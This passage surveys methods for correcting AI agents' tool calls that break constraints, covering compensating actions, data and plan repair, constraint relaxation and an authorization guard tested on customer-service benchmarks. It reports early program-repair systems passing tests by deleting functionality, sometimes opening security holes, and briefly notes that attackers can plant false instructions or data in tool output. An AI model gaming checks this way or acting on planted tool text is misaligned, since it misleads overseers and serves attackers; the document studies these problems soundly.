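Even a legitimate split creates the risk that one part succeeds and another fails. Suppose each payment fails 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Plan | Everything paid | Part paid | Nothing paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of $12,000 | 98% | – | 2% |
| Two payments | 96.04% | 3.92% | 0.04% |
| Twelve payments of $1,000 | 78.5% | 21.5% | Almost never |

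Fewer parts are therefore better, even when every split satisfies the rules.

Databases avoid partial results by grouping operations into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. This is difficult for long tasks and for tasks that involve several organisations, because no single system controls all the steps. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative called a *saga*. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes it, a saga breaks one transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a *compensating action* that can undo its effects. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ succeed and *T*₃ fails, the system carries out

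*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ compensate for the first two steps. The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

A compensating action is often a poor substitute for an undo. In *External Transaction Logic with Automatic Compensations*, Gomes and Alferes distinguish an agent's own records, which it can restore completely, from its actions in the outside world. In their medical example, a patient reacts badly to a drug. The agent can delete the drug from its list of successful treatments, but it can't remove the drug from the patient and can at best give another drug to counter it. When a programmer writes the compensating action by hand, nothing guarantees that it reverses the original. Gomes and Alferes show how an agent, such as a robot stacking supermarket shelves, can work out reversals by itself if it has a formal description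 of what its actions do.

Compensating for the $7,000 payment would mean asking the caterer for the money back. The caterer might refuse, and the request makes little sense when the principal owes the money anyway. Retrying the $5,000 payment would usually be better. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives an example in which no compensating action can return a user's deposit. It argues that when an agent's permission to act passes to another organisation's system, the digital token that grants the permission should also include the remedy. Otherwise, the remote agent has no remedy to carry out.

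Retrying is also risky because the first attempt may have worked. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message from a remote service doesn't prove that nothing happened. Payment services can recognise a repeated request if it carries the same unique key, but the agent can't add this protection to a service that doesn't support it. Agents built on language models make the problem worse because they may write a slightly different request the second time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, lists duplicated irreversible actions as one result of replaying steps after a restart.

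Before it begins, a system should know which steps it can undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all. Actions in the last group need explicit authorisation. A plan should therefore leave its irreversible steps until last if the steps can be done in any order. Ordering doesn't help with two equal payments to a caterer, because neither is easier to undo.

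### Checking the parts together before sending them

Holding back every outside effect until the whole plan has passed its checks removes some of the risk. *Cordon* (2026) does this for agents that use tools. A plan *T* can go ahead, or *commit*, only under three conditions:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

The plan must be valid under the constraints *C*, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. Its outside effects *E* must still be pending, and the system must be able to restore its local state, *W* and *D*. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which a task commits only if it meets its goal and preserves every required condition. With this arrangement, a guard could check the total of all the payments against a limit before any of them is sent.

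But Cordon checks a plan only before releasing its effects. It can discard the plan cleanly if the $5,000 payment violates a rule, but not if the bank rejects that payment after accepting the $7,000 one. By then, as *Cordon* acknowledges, the system can only compensate for the $7,000 payment or record it for audit.

Chang and Geng's Mnemosyne treats every action, correction and undo that a language model generates as a proposal that a fixed program accepts or rejects. The program also checks what depends on the step being undone. If some items in an order have shipped, it blocks an undo that would reverse the reservation those items depend on and issue a refund. Chang and Geng compared Mnemosyne with Temporal, a widely used program for running multi-step processes, on four cases. Temporal with conventional checks let through all four, three of which were invalid: a plan based on outdated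 facts, a correction that destroyed the evidence of the fault, and an undo that removed something later work depended on. With Mnemosyne's check added, only the valid case went through.

Chang and Geng also gave ten mid-task disruptions to each of four setups using Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. Mnemosyne admitted 24 of the 40 responses and rejected 16, and no invalid change went through. Since "invalid" means breaking the rules that Mnemosyne enforces, this mainly confirms that the program works as designed. Chang and Geng state that it can't catch hazards that the rules omit. The 16 rejections are more informative about the models, whose corrections were often unacceptable once some steps were irrevocable.

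Chang and Geng simulated a machine breakdown in six factory schedules and compared a local repair with recomputing the remaining schedule. The local repair changed 7.2 operations on average and the recomputation 59.8, but the recomputed schedules finished sooner. The local repair had the better combined score, 58.0 against 161.8 (lower is better), because the score penalizes every disturbance as well as delay.

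### When later work depends on the failed part

A system may have to undo one part of a plan after other parts have relied on it. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) calls such cases *commitment-sensitive*. In its example, an agent's first subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and its second picks a time and sends invitations. The agent then discovers that the calendar data were out of date. It can easily rerun the first subtask, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list may not include the time they mention.

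The DART system first identifies the subtask that failed, then looks for a saved point within it from which to resume. It rejects any point if returning to it would undo results that completed later work depends on, or would require reversing an action marked as irreversible. It chooses the latest of the remaining points. If none remains, it reruns the whole task instead of rolling back part of it.

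Yang and colleagues tested this on agents for navigation, scheduling and diagnosis, with failures placed so that earlier progress had to survive.

| Where the agent resumed | Success | Actions repeated (median): navigation | Scheduling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the whole task | 100% | 18 | 29 | 16.5 |
| Start of the failed subtask | 0% | – | – | – |
| Point chosen by DART | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

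A simpler method, which resumed from a fixed earlier stage, also succeeded in navigation and diagnosis, but it repeated four actions in navigation and five in diagnosis. In scheduling, it had no such stage to resume from after the agent had submitted its form.

In a separate audit of 47 failures, DART allowed 35 partial rollbacks, none of them unsafe, and blocked 12, none of them mistakenly. With only 35 rollbacks, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be a few in every hundred. DART relies on people to specify where each subtask ends, what it passes on and which effects may be reversed. It handles only failures that produce a visible signal.

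Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as safe but wasteful. That may hold in their tests, but an agent that has already paid the caterer $7,000 would pay again if it started over, unless the bank recognised the duplicate. Undoing the payment can also fail for reasons the agent's own system cannot detect. If the caterer has spent the money on food for the event, later work already depends on the payment, but no record available to the agent shows this.

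## Is the smallest correction the one the principal wanted?

The case for small corrections is that the proposed action is evidence of what the principal wants. The agent wrote the call in response to an instruction, so the payee, date and amount in it are usually close to what the principal had in mind. Every needless edit replaces a value that was probably right with one that has less evidence for it.

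### When the smallest change is the likeliest

De Sa, Ilyas and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Framework for Probabilistic Unclean Databases*, made this argument precise. They suppose that somebody intended a clean database *I* and that errors turned it into the observed database *J*. The best repair is then the *I* with the highest value of

Pr(*I*) · Pr(*J* | *I*),

which multiplies how plausible *I* was to begin with by how likely errors were to turn it into *J*. Spelling checkers work on the same principle.

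Suppose an agent tries to book Room A for Tuesday, when Room A is closed, and the principal wanted a booking that the rules allow. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of getting the room wrong and, independently, the same chance of getting the day wrong, the chance that only the room is wrong is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75 per cent. The chance that both are wrong is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. An error in the room alone is 19 times as likely as an error in both, which is a good reason to change one value and keep the other.

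De Sa and colleagues proved that the cheapest set of value changes is also the likeliest intention under certain conditions. The constraints must be practically unbreakable, errors in different columns must be independent, and the cost of changing an observed value *v* to *a* must be

−log( Pr(*a* was intended) · Pr(an error turned *a* into *v*) ).

A similar result has been proved for deletions, where a row's weight is the log odds that the row was intended rather than added by an error.

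An agent can easily break these conditions. In the caterer example, the principal wanted exactly what the rule forbids, so there is no error to undo. The proposed call is still useful evidence because it names the caterer and the full amount owed, but the penalty for changing it must now reflect what the principal would lose, not how likely the agent was to make a mistake.

Errors may also occur together. Suppose an agent fills in the address and phone number for a delivery, and the guard rejects the address because it lies outside the delivery area. In 4 per cent of calls, the agent opens the wrong customer's record, which makes both fields wrong. Otherwise, it gets each field wrong 1 per cent of the time. Each field is still wrong in about 5 per cent of calls, as in the room example, but both are wrong about four times as often as the address alone. Changing only the address would therefore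 usually leave another customer's phone number on the delivery.

### When a minimal change keeps the wrong value

A violated constraint often shows that something is wrong but not what. *HoloClean* (Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Chicago's food inspection records. Three records list the same business at the same address, two with the zip code 60609 and one with 60608. A rule allows only one zip code per business, so the smallest repair changes 60608 to 60609. But a list of Chicago addresses places the business in 60608, so the two records with 60609 are wrong.

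Rekatsinas and colleagues built HoloClean, a system that uses both the constraints and patterns in the data to estimate the most probable value of each doubtful entry. They compared it with an earlier method that relied on constraints and minimal change.

| Data | Correct repairs, minimal change | Correct repairs, HoloClean |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 52% | 100% |
| Flight times | 0% | 89% |
| Chicago food inspections | 14% | 77% |
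| Physicians | 52% | 93% |

The flight times came from websites that often disagreed, and most of the entries were unreliable, so keeping as many as possible preserved mostly errors. HoloClean could estimate which websites to trust. The hospital data weaken the argument from evidence more, because about half of the minimal method's changes were incorrect even though only about 5 per cent of the values were wrong.

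### The missing box in the building plan

The correct repair can also be larger than the smallest one because something the rule doesn't mention is missing. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (Lin, Fierro and colleagues, 2027) studies this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, for the heating and ventilation of buildings. In one example, a rule requires each zone of a building to connect to exactly one air-handling unit, and a zone has lost its connection. Adding one link between the unit's outlet and the zone's inlet satisfies the rule. But the building's equipment schedule lists a variable air volume box, which regulates airflow, between the unit and the zone. The correct repair adds the box, its connection points and the links on either side.

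Lin and colleagues tested a repair agent on graphs of two buildings, a five-room prototype and a laboratory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They treated each graph as correct, planted between 2 and 35 faults at a time, and had the agent repair the result. The agent attempted each of the 480 cases twice, once with only the graph and the rules, and once when it could also question a second agent that searched the building's documents, such as equipment schedules and drawings.

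All but 6 of the 960 attempts ended with a graph that satisfied every rule. Lin and colleagues also scored the edits by F1, which is 1 when the agent makes exactly the edits that undo the planted faults and falls if it misses some or adds others. Without the documents, the scores for the six groups of cases ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, because a different repair that described the building equally well would also lower the score. The agent was free to make large repairs, so the scores don't measure how often the smallest repair is wrong. But they show that an agent can satisfy 1,782 constraints and still get many of the facts wrong.

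Access to the documents had very uneven effects.

| What the repair had to recover | Median change in score, laboratory | Median change in score, prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that engineers usually document, such as what a sensor measures | +0.357 | +0.080 |
| The graph's standard terms for engineering concepts | +0.043 | +0.051 |
| Structures that the graph format requires, such as connection points | −0.126 | +0.035 |

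Access to the documents improved 77 of 80 cases for documented facts in the laboratory, but made 67 of 80 cases worse for structures. In one failure, a damper had lost the link to its connection point. Without the documents, the agent searched the graph for "Damper 14" and found the right point. With them, it learned that the damper's inlet was a return-air duct, searched for that phrase instead, found nothing, and created a duplicate.

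Lin and colleagues then trained a small model to use the kinds of links involved to predict when the documents would help. Following its predictions worked better than never consulting the documents in five of the six groups of cases, and always used less computation than making them available for every repair. A language model given the same choice allowed access to them at least 99 per cent of the time.

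For a payment, the contract behind the invoice can serve the same purpose as the equipment schedule. If the caterer's contract requires $5,000 now and $7,000 after the event, the right payment today is $5,000, even though $10,000 is closer to what the agent proposed.

### Edits that only work together

Suppose a principal wants 240 glasses and the agent orders 20 boxes of 12 from a supplier that sells only single glasses. Changing the unit from "box" to "glass" satisfies the supplier's rule with one edit, but the principal gets 20 glasses because the quantity was correct only for boxes of 12.

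Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, measure this kind of dependence in repairs that language models propose. They divide a repair into its *targets*, which are the records it changes, and its *update*, which is the change it makes to them. Because they plant each fault themselves, they know the correct targets and the correct update. They run the model's proposal, then run it again with the correct targets, with the correct update, and with both. The score for each run is the *recovery rate*,

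*R* = (*L*₀ − *L*) / (*L*₀ − *L*\*),

where *L*₀ is the error before any repair, *L* the error after this one, and *L*\* the error after the correct one. A rate of 1 matches the correct repair, and a negative rate means that the repair did harm.

Suppose there are ten orders of $100, and a fault has raised three of them to $125. The correct repair lowers those three by 20 per cent, but a model proposes to lower all ten by 5 per cent. If error is the sum of squared differences from the true amounts, the recovery rates are as follows.

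| Orders changed | Lower by 5% (proposed) | Lower by 20% (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten (proposed) | 0.34 | −0.49 |
| The three inflated ones (correct) | 0.44 | 1 |

Correcting only the percentage is worse than correcting nothing, because it takes $20 off seven orders that were right. The model had chosen the orders poorly, but its low figure of 5 per cent had limited the damage.

Ye and Hu found the same pattern in a database of about 600,000 generated transactions. Three models proposed 108 repairs, and correcting only the update made 17 of them worse. In all 17, the model had selected rows that the fault hadn't affected.

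Their traffic experiments give more support to keeping much of a failed proposal, provided one knows which part to keep. The models had to infer from road counts which journeys in a simulated city had the wrong number of trips. In 54 proposals that covered few of the affected journeys, the average recovery rate was 0.11. Adjusting the size of the change raised it to 0.44 at best, while correcting the targets and keeping the model's own update raised it to 0.79.

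Without the correct answer, finding that part takes trial and error. Ye and Hu had each model make two proposals, swapped their targets and updates to create two more, and simulated all four. Choosing the best of the four gave an average recovery rate of 0.616, compared with 0.580 for choosing between the original two. The gain is small, and there was no gain in 56 of 72 trials. An agent can't try four bank transfers to see which works best, although it could try four draft schedules.

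### Patches that passed by removing code

Automatic program repair offers older evidence of what happens when a search is guided only by constraints. GenProg, RSRepair and AE, three systems from the early 2010s, generated many candidate patches for a faulty program and accepted those that passed a set of tests. GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 faults.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 faults, none of the reported patches produced the right output even on the tests, partly because some tests checked only that the program ended without an error code. Most of the patches that did pass were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. A follow-up, *An Analysis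 of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), gives the number of correct patches.

| System | Patches that passed the tests | Equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two faults. Some of its incorrect patches removed features people wanted or opened security holes. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it matched or beat the other three systems. Kali's patches passed the tests for 27 faults and correctly repaired three.

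Deleting a feature carries no penalty if no test covers it, just as paying the caterer nothing carries no penalty when the only rule is a cap. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed GenProg's incorrect patches and ran it again, the tests ruled those patches out, but GenProg found no others. Prophet, a later system, did better by learning from human programmers' patches, and correctly repaired 14 of the faults.

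Deletion is sometimes correct. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a fault in the PHP programming language that the developers fixed by removing an entire conditional statement. Kali's patch had the same effect.

More recently, language models have shown the opposite problem by changing too much. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on small faults with known minimal fixes. Many strong models fixed the fault but also added checks or reorganised calculations that were already correct. GPT-5.5 solved 82 per cent of the tasks at a high reasoning setting, but its excess edits were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

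Models do better on whole software projects. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models to find which individual blocks of code were unnecessary. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, 11 of the models left less unnecessary code than human developers had, and only three left more. This way of judging a patch resembles minimality by set inclusion, since a long patch passes if every part of it is needed. It also suits corrections to an agent's plan, because a principal has little reason to object to a large correction if every step is needed.

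### Staying close to a plan for its own sake

Another reason to prefer small changes doesn't depend on guessing what anyone meant. When events spoil a plan, an agent can either adapt it or plan again from scratch. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that staying close to the old plan is valuable in itself. In their experiments, adapting a plan preserved more of it than replanning did, and could also be quicker. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, explain that stability matters when people have put considerable effort into checking the old plan.

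Both papers measure the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ as

*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

the number of actions dropped plus the number added. This is the symmetric difference from the 1999 definition of a repair, except that planners count the differences and consider only plans that reach the goal. Doing nothing therefore wins only if the goal has already been met.

Saetti and Scala found a way to make an ordinary planner minimise this distance. Each new action added or old action left out adds 1 to a plan's score, and reused actions add nothing, so the plan with the lowest score is the closest to the old one. They tested this on 318 problems, each with a few random changes to the starting situation. With a basic search method, repairing the old plan solved 189 problems, compared with 118 for planning from scratch. With one of the strongest planners available, planning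 from scratch solved slightly more, 243 against 229, but its plans were much further from the old ones. In one group of problems, they differed from the old plan by 36 actions on average, compared with 12 for the repaired plans.

Keeping a plan stable has value only if somebody relies on it. If the principal approved a travel plan yesterday and colleagues have arranged meetings around it, changing a hotel for no reason creates work for several people. If the agent drafted the plan a second ago and nobody has seen it, the only reason to stay close to it is that it may reflect what the principal wants.

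The measure also ignores the order of actions, so cancelling a flight before booking its replacement is at distance zero from the safer order.

### Building the principal's intent into the measure

A measure that follows intent more closely has to know what the action is for. One way is to add a goal *G* to the weighted distance used for databases. If *x* stands for the proposed arguments and *x*′ for the corrected ones, the guard or agent then chooses the *x*′ that minimises

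Σ *w*ⱼ · *d*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ, *x*′ⱼ), subject to every constraint and to the goal *G*,

where *d*ⱼ is the distance that argument *j* moves and *w*ⱼ is its weight. As with the caterer's bill, the goal rules out doing nothing. If edits belong together, the goal also has to connect them. For the glasses, it would require the quantity times the number of glasses per unit to equal 240.

A stated goal is nearly always incomplete, as the program tests were. "The invoice is paid in full" leaves out which account the money should come from, so a search could satisfy it by drawing on the wrong one. The weights make this less likely by putting a large penalty on changing the account, even though nobody mentioned it. The weights have to come from knowledge of the task, and a value the principal stated should weigh more than one the agent filled in. Small edits to arguments can still be the right ones, and agents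 that later made the edits found by Sankar and colleagues' search usually completed their tasks.

Outside evidence can change which correction is most likely to be right. In the earlier example of booking Room A on Tuesday, the only alternatives might be Room B on Tuesday and Room A on Wednesday. If the agent gets the room wrong in 4 per cent of calls and the day wrong in 1 per cent, changing the room is about four times as likely to be right as changing the day. The agent might then find an email in which the visitor mentions Wednesday. If such an email is 20 times as likely when the meeting is on Wednesday as when it is on Tuesday, the odds become about five to one in favour of changing the day.

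The email is reliable evidence only if its source is reliable. An attacker who can plant a false instruction in a tool's output can also plant a false date or contract. A correction based on that false information would satisfy every rule while serving the attacker. Documents that the principal wrote or approved are therefore safer evidence than text that arrived from outside.

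## When should the constraint change instead of the action?

Dropping, editing and splitting an action all leave the constraint unchanged. But a violation shows only that the action and the constraint conflict. If a traveller sets a $100 limit for a flight and the agent proposes one for $120, the agent could look for a cheaper flight, or the traveller could raise the limit.

One reason to change a constraint is that it was written incorrectly, like the language model's ban on all pouring. Another is that it is out of date. Or the owner may have meant exactly what it says, but would rather relax it than go without the flight.

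### Repairing data and rules together

Chiang and Miller (2011), in *A unified model for data and constraint repair*, raised this problem for databases. Business rules change over time, so a row that violates a constraint may be correct and the constraint obsolete. Their method scores changes to the data and changes to the rules on a single scale, so it can compare the two kinds of repair directly.

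Beskales, Ilyas and colleagues (2013), in *On the Relative Trust between Inconsistent Data and Inaccurate Constraints*, objected that a single scale hides a judgement about whether to trust the data or the constraints. In their example, employees in a table who share a first name and surname must have the same income, but three pairs of rows break this rule.

| Name | Birth dates | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
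| Danielle Blake | 9 December 1970 in both rows | 120,000 and 100,000 |
| Hong Li | 27 October 1972 and 8 March 1979 | 90,000 and 84,000 |
| Ning Wu | 3 and 8 November 1982 | 90,000 and 95,000 |

The two Hong Lis are probably different people, in which case the rule is wrong to require their incomes to match. The two Blake rows probably describe one person, so an income in those rows is probably wrong. Requiring more columns to match before the incomes have to match weakens the rule, so fewer incomes need to change.

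| Columns that must match | Incomes to change |
|---|---|
| Name | 3 |
| Name and birth date | 1 |
| Name, birth date and phone number | 0 |

Beskales and colleagues call a combination of new rules and new data minimal if no other consistent combination is closer to the original rules or the original data without being further from the other. Which combinations are minimal depends on how one measures a change to a rule. Counting added columns would favour adding only the phone number, which removes every violation. But no two rows share a phone number, so the rule would no longer forbid anything in the table. Relaxing a rule until it is useless can therefore count as a small change. To prevent this, Beskales and colleagues suggest giving more weight to added columns that come close to identifying a single row.

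The user sets τ, the largest number of data changes allowed, according to how much they trust the data. The method finds the rules closest to the originals that the data can satisfy with at most τ changes. In the example, τ = 3 keeps the rule unchanged, τ = 1 or 2 adds the birth date to it, and τ = 0 also adds the phone number. Trying every value of τ produces all the minimal repairs, which a person can compare.

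To test this, Beskales and colleagues took 5,000 rows of census data and a rule that held in them, then damaged the data, the rule, or both. When they damaged only the rule, their method scored 0.72 out of 1 for restoring the originals. Chiang and Miller's method scored 0 because it kept the faulty rule and changed correct data. When they damaged both, their method scored only 0.26, and Chiang and Miller's scored 0.08 or less. Each score comes from the method's best setting, which can't be identified without already knowing the right answer.

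Whether an agent's constraint should change often depends more on who has the authority to change it than on how much the constraint is trusted. The rule about incomes is a guess about how names relate to people, so evidence can prove it wrong. The $100 limit applies because the traveller set it, and it stops applying when the traveller changes it.

### Finding the requirements to relax

When several requirements together make a task impossible, it helps to find out which ones clash. The method in *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) starts with all the requirements and tries removing each in turn, leaving it out if the rest still conflict. The remaining requirements form a minimal conflict, meaning that each one is necessary for the clash. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) made the search faster by testing requirements in groups instead of one at a time. It also uses a ranking of the requirements so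 that those the user considers most important can be kept.

A user can't always decide what to give up from one minimal conflict, because there may be others. Felfernig and Schubert, in *A Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets*, give the example of a customer who wants an estate car that uses four litres of fuel per 100 kilometres and has four-wheel drive. The manufacturer offers four-wheel drive only on one type of car and four-litre consumption only on city cars, and neither is an estate. Any two of the three wishes conflict, so the customer has to give up two.

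The FastDiag algorithm finds a minimal set of requirements to give up without first listing the conflicts. Here is how it works for a customer who cares most about four-wheel drive and least about the estate body.

1. Drop the estate body. The other two wishes still conflict.
2. Drop the fuel consumption too. A car now exists, so four-wheel drive can stay.
3. Restore the estate body and drop only the fuel consumption. No such car exists, so both wishes have to go.

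If the ranking were reversed, the customer would keep the estate body instead.

A requirement can often be weakened instead of dropped entirely. The algorithm in *Counterfactual explanation through constraint relaxation* (Gupta, O'Sullivan and Quesada, 2025) keeps requirements intact until adding another would make the task impossible. It drops the ones that don't fit, then tightens those again step by step for as long as a solution exists. If the cheapest flight cost $120, it would drop the $100 limit and then restore it at $120. In a demonstration with 16 requirements about the timing of tasks, 11 could not stay as they were, but 5 of those only needed to be weakened.

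Planning systems that use language models can present such relaxations in conversation. When a user asks how to make a task solvable, the system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) lists sets of goals, and the user could give up any one set. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), the model receives the conflicting constraints, looks up flights, and suggests a different destination city.

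### Whose constraint is it?

In FastDiag, Felfernig and Schubert separate the customer's wishes for a car, which the algorithm may drop, from the manufacturer's catalogue, which it must leave unchanged. An agent likewise needs to separate its constraints by who has the right to change them.

| Constraint | Who can relax it |
|---|---|
| "Spend at most $100 on this flight" | The traveller who said it |
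| Employees may not book fares above $500 | The employer, or a manager with authority to make exceptions |
| The airline doesn't refund this type of ticket | The airline |
| Banks must report large cash transactions | The legislature or the regulator |

A constraint's importance doesn't determine who may change it. Fröhlich and colleagues divide constraints into hard ones, which every repair must satisfy, and soft ones, which a repair may violate to some extent. A traveller's price limit can be hard, so that the agent must not exceed it at all, but the traveller can still raise it. An employee can't abolish an employer's preference for one airline, even if that preference is soft.

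The wording of a limit may not show its purpose or its owner. "No fare above $500" could come from a careful traveller or from the employer's travel policy, so the guard also needs a record of the owner.

### The Authorization Closure Graph

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that keeps the proposed action fixed and works out which facts or approvals are still needed before it can run. In this paper, a repair means supplying those items without changing the call. (This group is different from the developers of AgentSpec.)

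The guard keeps a graph with three kinds of node. *Authority* nodes record what the user has approved or limited. *Evidence* nodes record facts from trusted sources, such as the current fare. *Derived* nodes hold values or consequences that the guard computes from other nodes, such as the amount of a payment. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first, and the arrows never form a loop. Every node has a version number, and each derived node also lists the versions of the nodes it came from.

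For the flight, the graph could have an evidence node for the fare, an authority node for the $100 limit, and a derived node for the payment. If the fare rises from $80 to $120, the version numbers no longer match and the guard recomputes the payment. The new payment is up to date, but it isn't authorised because it exceeds the limit.

Only nodes that depend on the change need updating. If two passengers are travelling and the user changes passenger B's date, the guard discards B's flight but keeps everything the user has approved for passenger A.

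A developer assigns each derived node one of three *authority modes*:

- *Inherit* applies when the node adds no new consequence. It has authority if the nodes that it draws its authority from do.
- *Bounded* requires the same and also that a stated limit holds, such as the price limit.
- *Confirm* requires the user to approve the current value itself. If a traveller pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate, the remaining $152 is lost, and the traveller has to approve that loss separately.

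For a derived node *v*, the guard computes

Inherit: auth(*v*) = avail(*v*) · ∏ auth(*u*)

Bounded: auth(*v*) = avail(*v*) · *b*(*v*) · ∏ auth(*u*)

Confirm: auth(*v*) = avail(*v*) · *q*(*v*)

Every term is 0 or 1. Avail(*v*) is 1 if the value is up to date, *b*(*v*) is 1 if the limit holds, and *q*(*v*) is 1 if the user has approved this version of the value. The product ∏ runs over the nodes *u* that *v* draws its authority from. If no such nodes exist, *v* has no authority in the first two modes.

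The guard then sorts the problems with an action into two sets. Set *B* holds definite reasons to refuse it, including any violation of a business rule. Set *M* holds missing facts and approvals, including the user's consent to exceed their own limit. If *B* contains anything, the guard blocks the action. If *B* is empty but *M* is not, it asks for what is missing. If both are empty, it authorises the action, subject to a last check that nothing has changed.

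This graph records only the user's authority, so the guard treats every business rule as fixed. That would be too strict for the caterer's invoice if a manager could approve the full $12,000. To handle that case, the graph would need to include the manager as a second source of authority.

### Why the minimal set is unique

The guard doesn't ask for everything in *M*, because some missing items will follow from others. It asks for

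*F* = { *m* ∈ *M* : there is no *m*′ ∈ *M* with *m*′ ≺ *m* },

where *m*′ ≺ *m* means that *m* depends on *m*′ through Inherit steps alone. Suppose the guard lacks the fare, the subtotal that depends on the fare, the total that depends on the subtotal, and the user's approval of a lost certificate balance. It asks for only the fare and the approval, since it can compute the other two.

Wang and colleagues proved that *F* is the only smallest set that covers everything missing. Moving repeatedly from any missing item to a missing item it depends on must end at an item in *F*, because the graph is finite and has no loops. *F* therefore covers all of *M*. Any set that covers *M* must also include every item in *F*, because no item in *F* follows from another missing item.

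The customer who wanted an estate car had three minimal sets to choose from, because giving up any two wishes was enough. The guard's problem has only one answer because the action is fixed and needs every item in *M*, so the guard only removes the redundant requests.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the user will agree, or that one round of questions will be enough. Looking up the fare may show that it exceeds the limit, which leads to another request. The proof also doesn't guarantee the shortest conversation, because a different flight might need no approval.

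If the fare is $120 and the limit is $100, the guard shows the user the booking, the price, the $20 excess and which booking the new limit would cover. The user has to explicitly raise the limit for passenger B, and passenger A's approvals stay as they were. The guard then checks the same booking again and withholds the call if the fare has changed.

### Tests on airline and retail tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the guard on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. They used the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.6-Flash. An agent's change to the records counted as unsafe if it broke the policy or lacked proper authorisation. Two separate GPT-5.6-Sol reviewers judged each change without knowing which guard was in use, and a person settled their disagreements.

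The comparison included AgentSpec and two other guards. ToolGuard turns written policies into checks for each tool, and Progent restricts the agent's privileges and updates them during the task. The results below combine the three models.

| Guard | Runs with an unsafe change (of 492) | Airline tasks completed safely | Retail tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 53% | 75% |
| AgentSpec | 41 | 59% | 77% |
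| ToolGuard | 43 | 55% | 62% |
| Progent | 45 | 55% | 55% |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 8 | 72% | 79% |

Unsafe runs fell from 75 to 8 while the agents completed more tasks safely, so the drop didn't come from refusing more work. The retail results are closer. AgentSpec completed nearly as many tasks safely, and DeepSeek did slightly better with no guard (86.8 against 85.1 per cent). Each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few tasks could be chance. A language model played the customers, and real customers might approve requests without reading them.

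Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the guard and repeated the airline tasks with all three models.

| Version of the guard | Runs with an unsafe change (of 150) | Completed safely (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 49 | 80 |
| Checks each action but doesn't request specific missing items | 19 | 95 |
| Requests missing items but forgets approvals between actions | 14 | 103 |
| Discards all approvals after a change and requests everything missing | 18 | 97 |
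| Discards all approvals after a change but requests only the minimal set | 21 | 98 |
| Keeps unaffected approvals but requests everything missing | 16 | 98 |
| Needs no separate approval for consequences, such as a lost balance | 18 | 100 |
| Keeps separate approvals for each member of a group | 18 | 100 |
| Complete | 6 | 108 |

Checking each action accounts for most of the improvement in safety. The complete guard did best, but it's harder to judge how much the minimal set contributed. It isn't obvious why requesting a few redundant items would lead to more unsafe changes, and because each task was run only once, some of the gap between 98 and 108 safe completions may be due to chance.

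### ClosureBench

Ordinary conversations rarely involve many permission changes at once, so Wang and colleagues built ClosureBench from actions that DeepSeek had proposed in earlier runs. They added two, four or eight branches of dependent requirements to each action, then made a change, such as withdrawing an approval or making a business condition false. The main results cover 936 cases. The tests run on fixed rules, without a language model.

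Each method could get answers for only a limited number of missing items. A case counted as a safe success if the method reached the correct decision within that limit and never executed an unauthorised action.

| Method | Safe success, 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers | Unsafe cases with 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse old approvals without checking them | 25% | 25% | 25% | 702 |
| Discard earlier approvals before the final check | 25% | 25% | 75% | 0 |
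| Discard all approvals after any change | 37.5% | 37.5% | 79.2% | 0 |
| Skip separate approval of consequences | 58.3% | 58.3% | 62.5% | 351 |
| Keep unaffected approvals, request everything missing | 50% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 0 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 75% | 91.7% | 100% | 0 |

With four answers, the graph reached 91.7 per cent, while requesting every missing item reached 69.4 per cent and needed 16 answers to match the graph. Both methods were completely safe, so requesting the minimal set took fewer questions without lowering the standard for approval.

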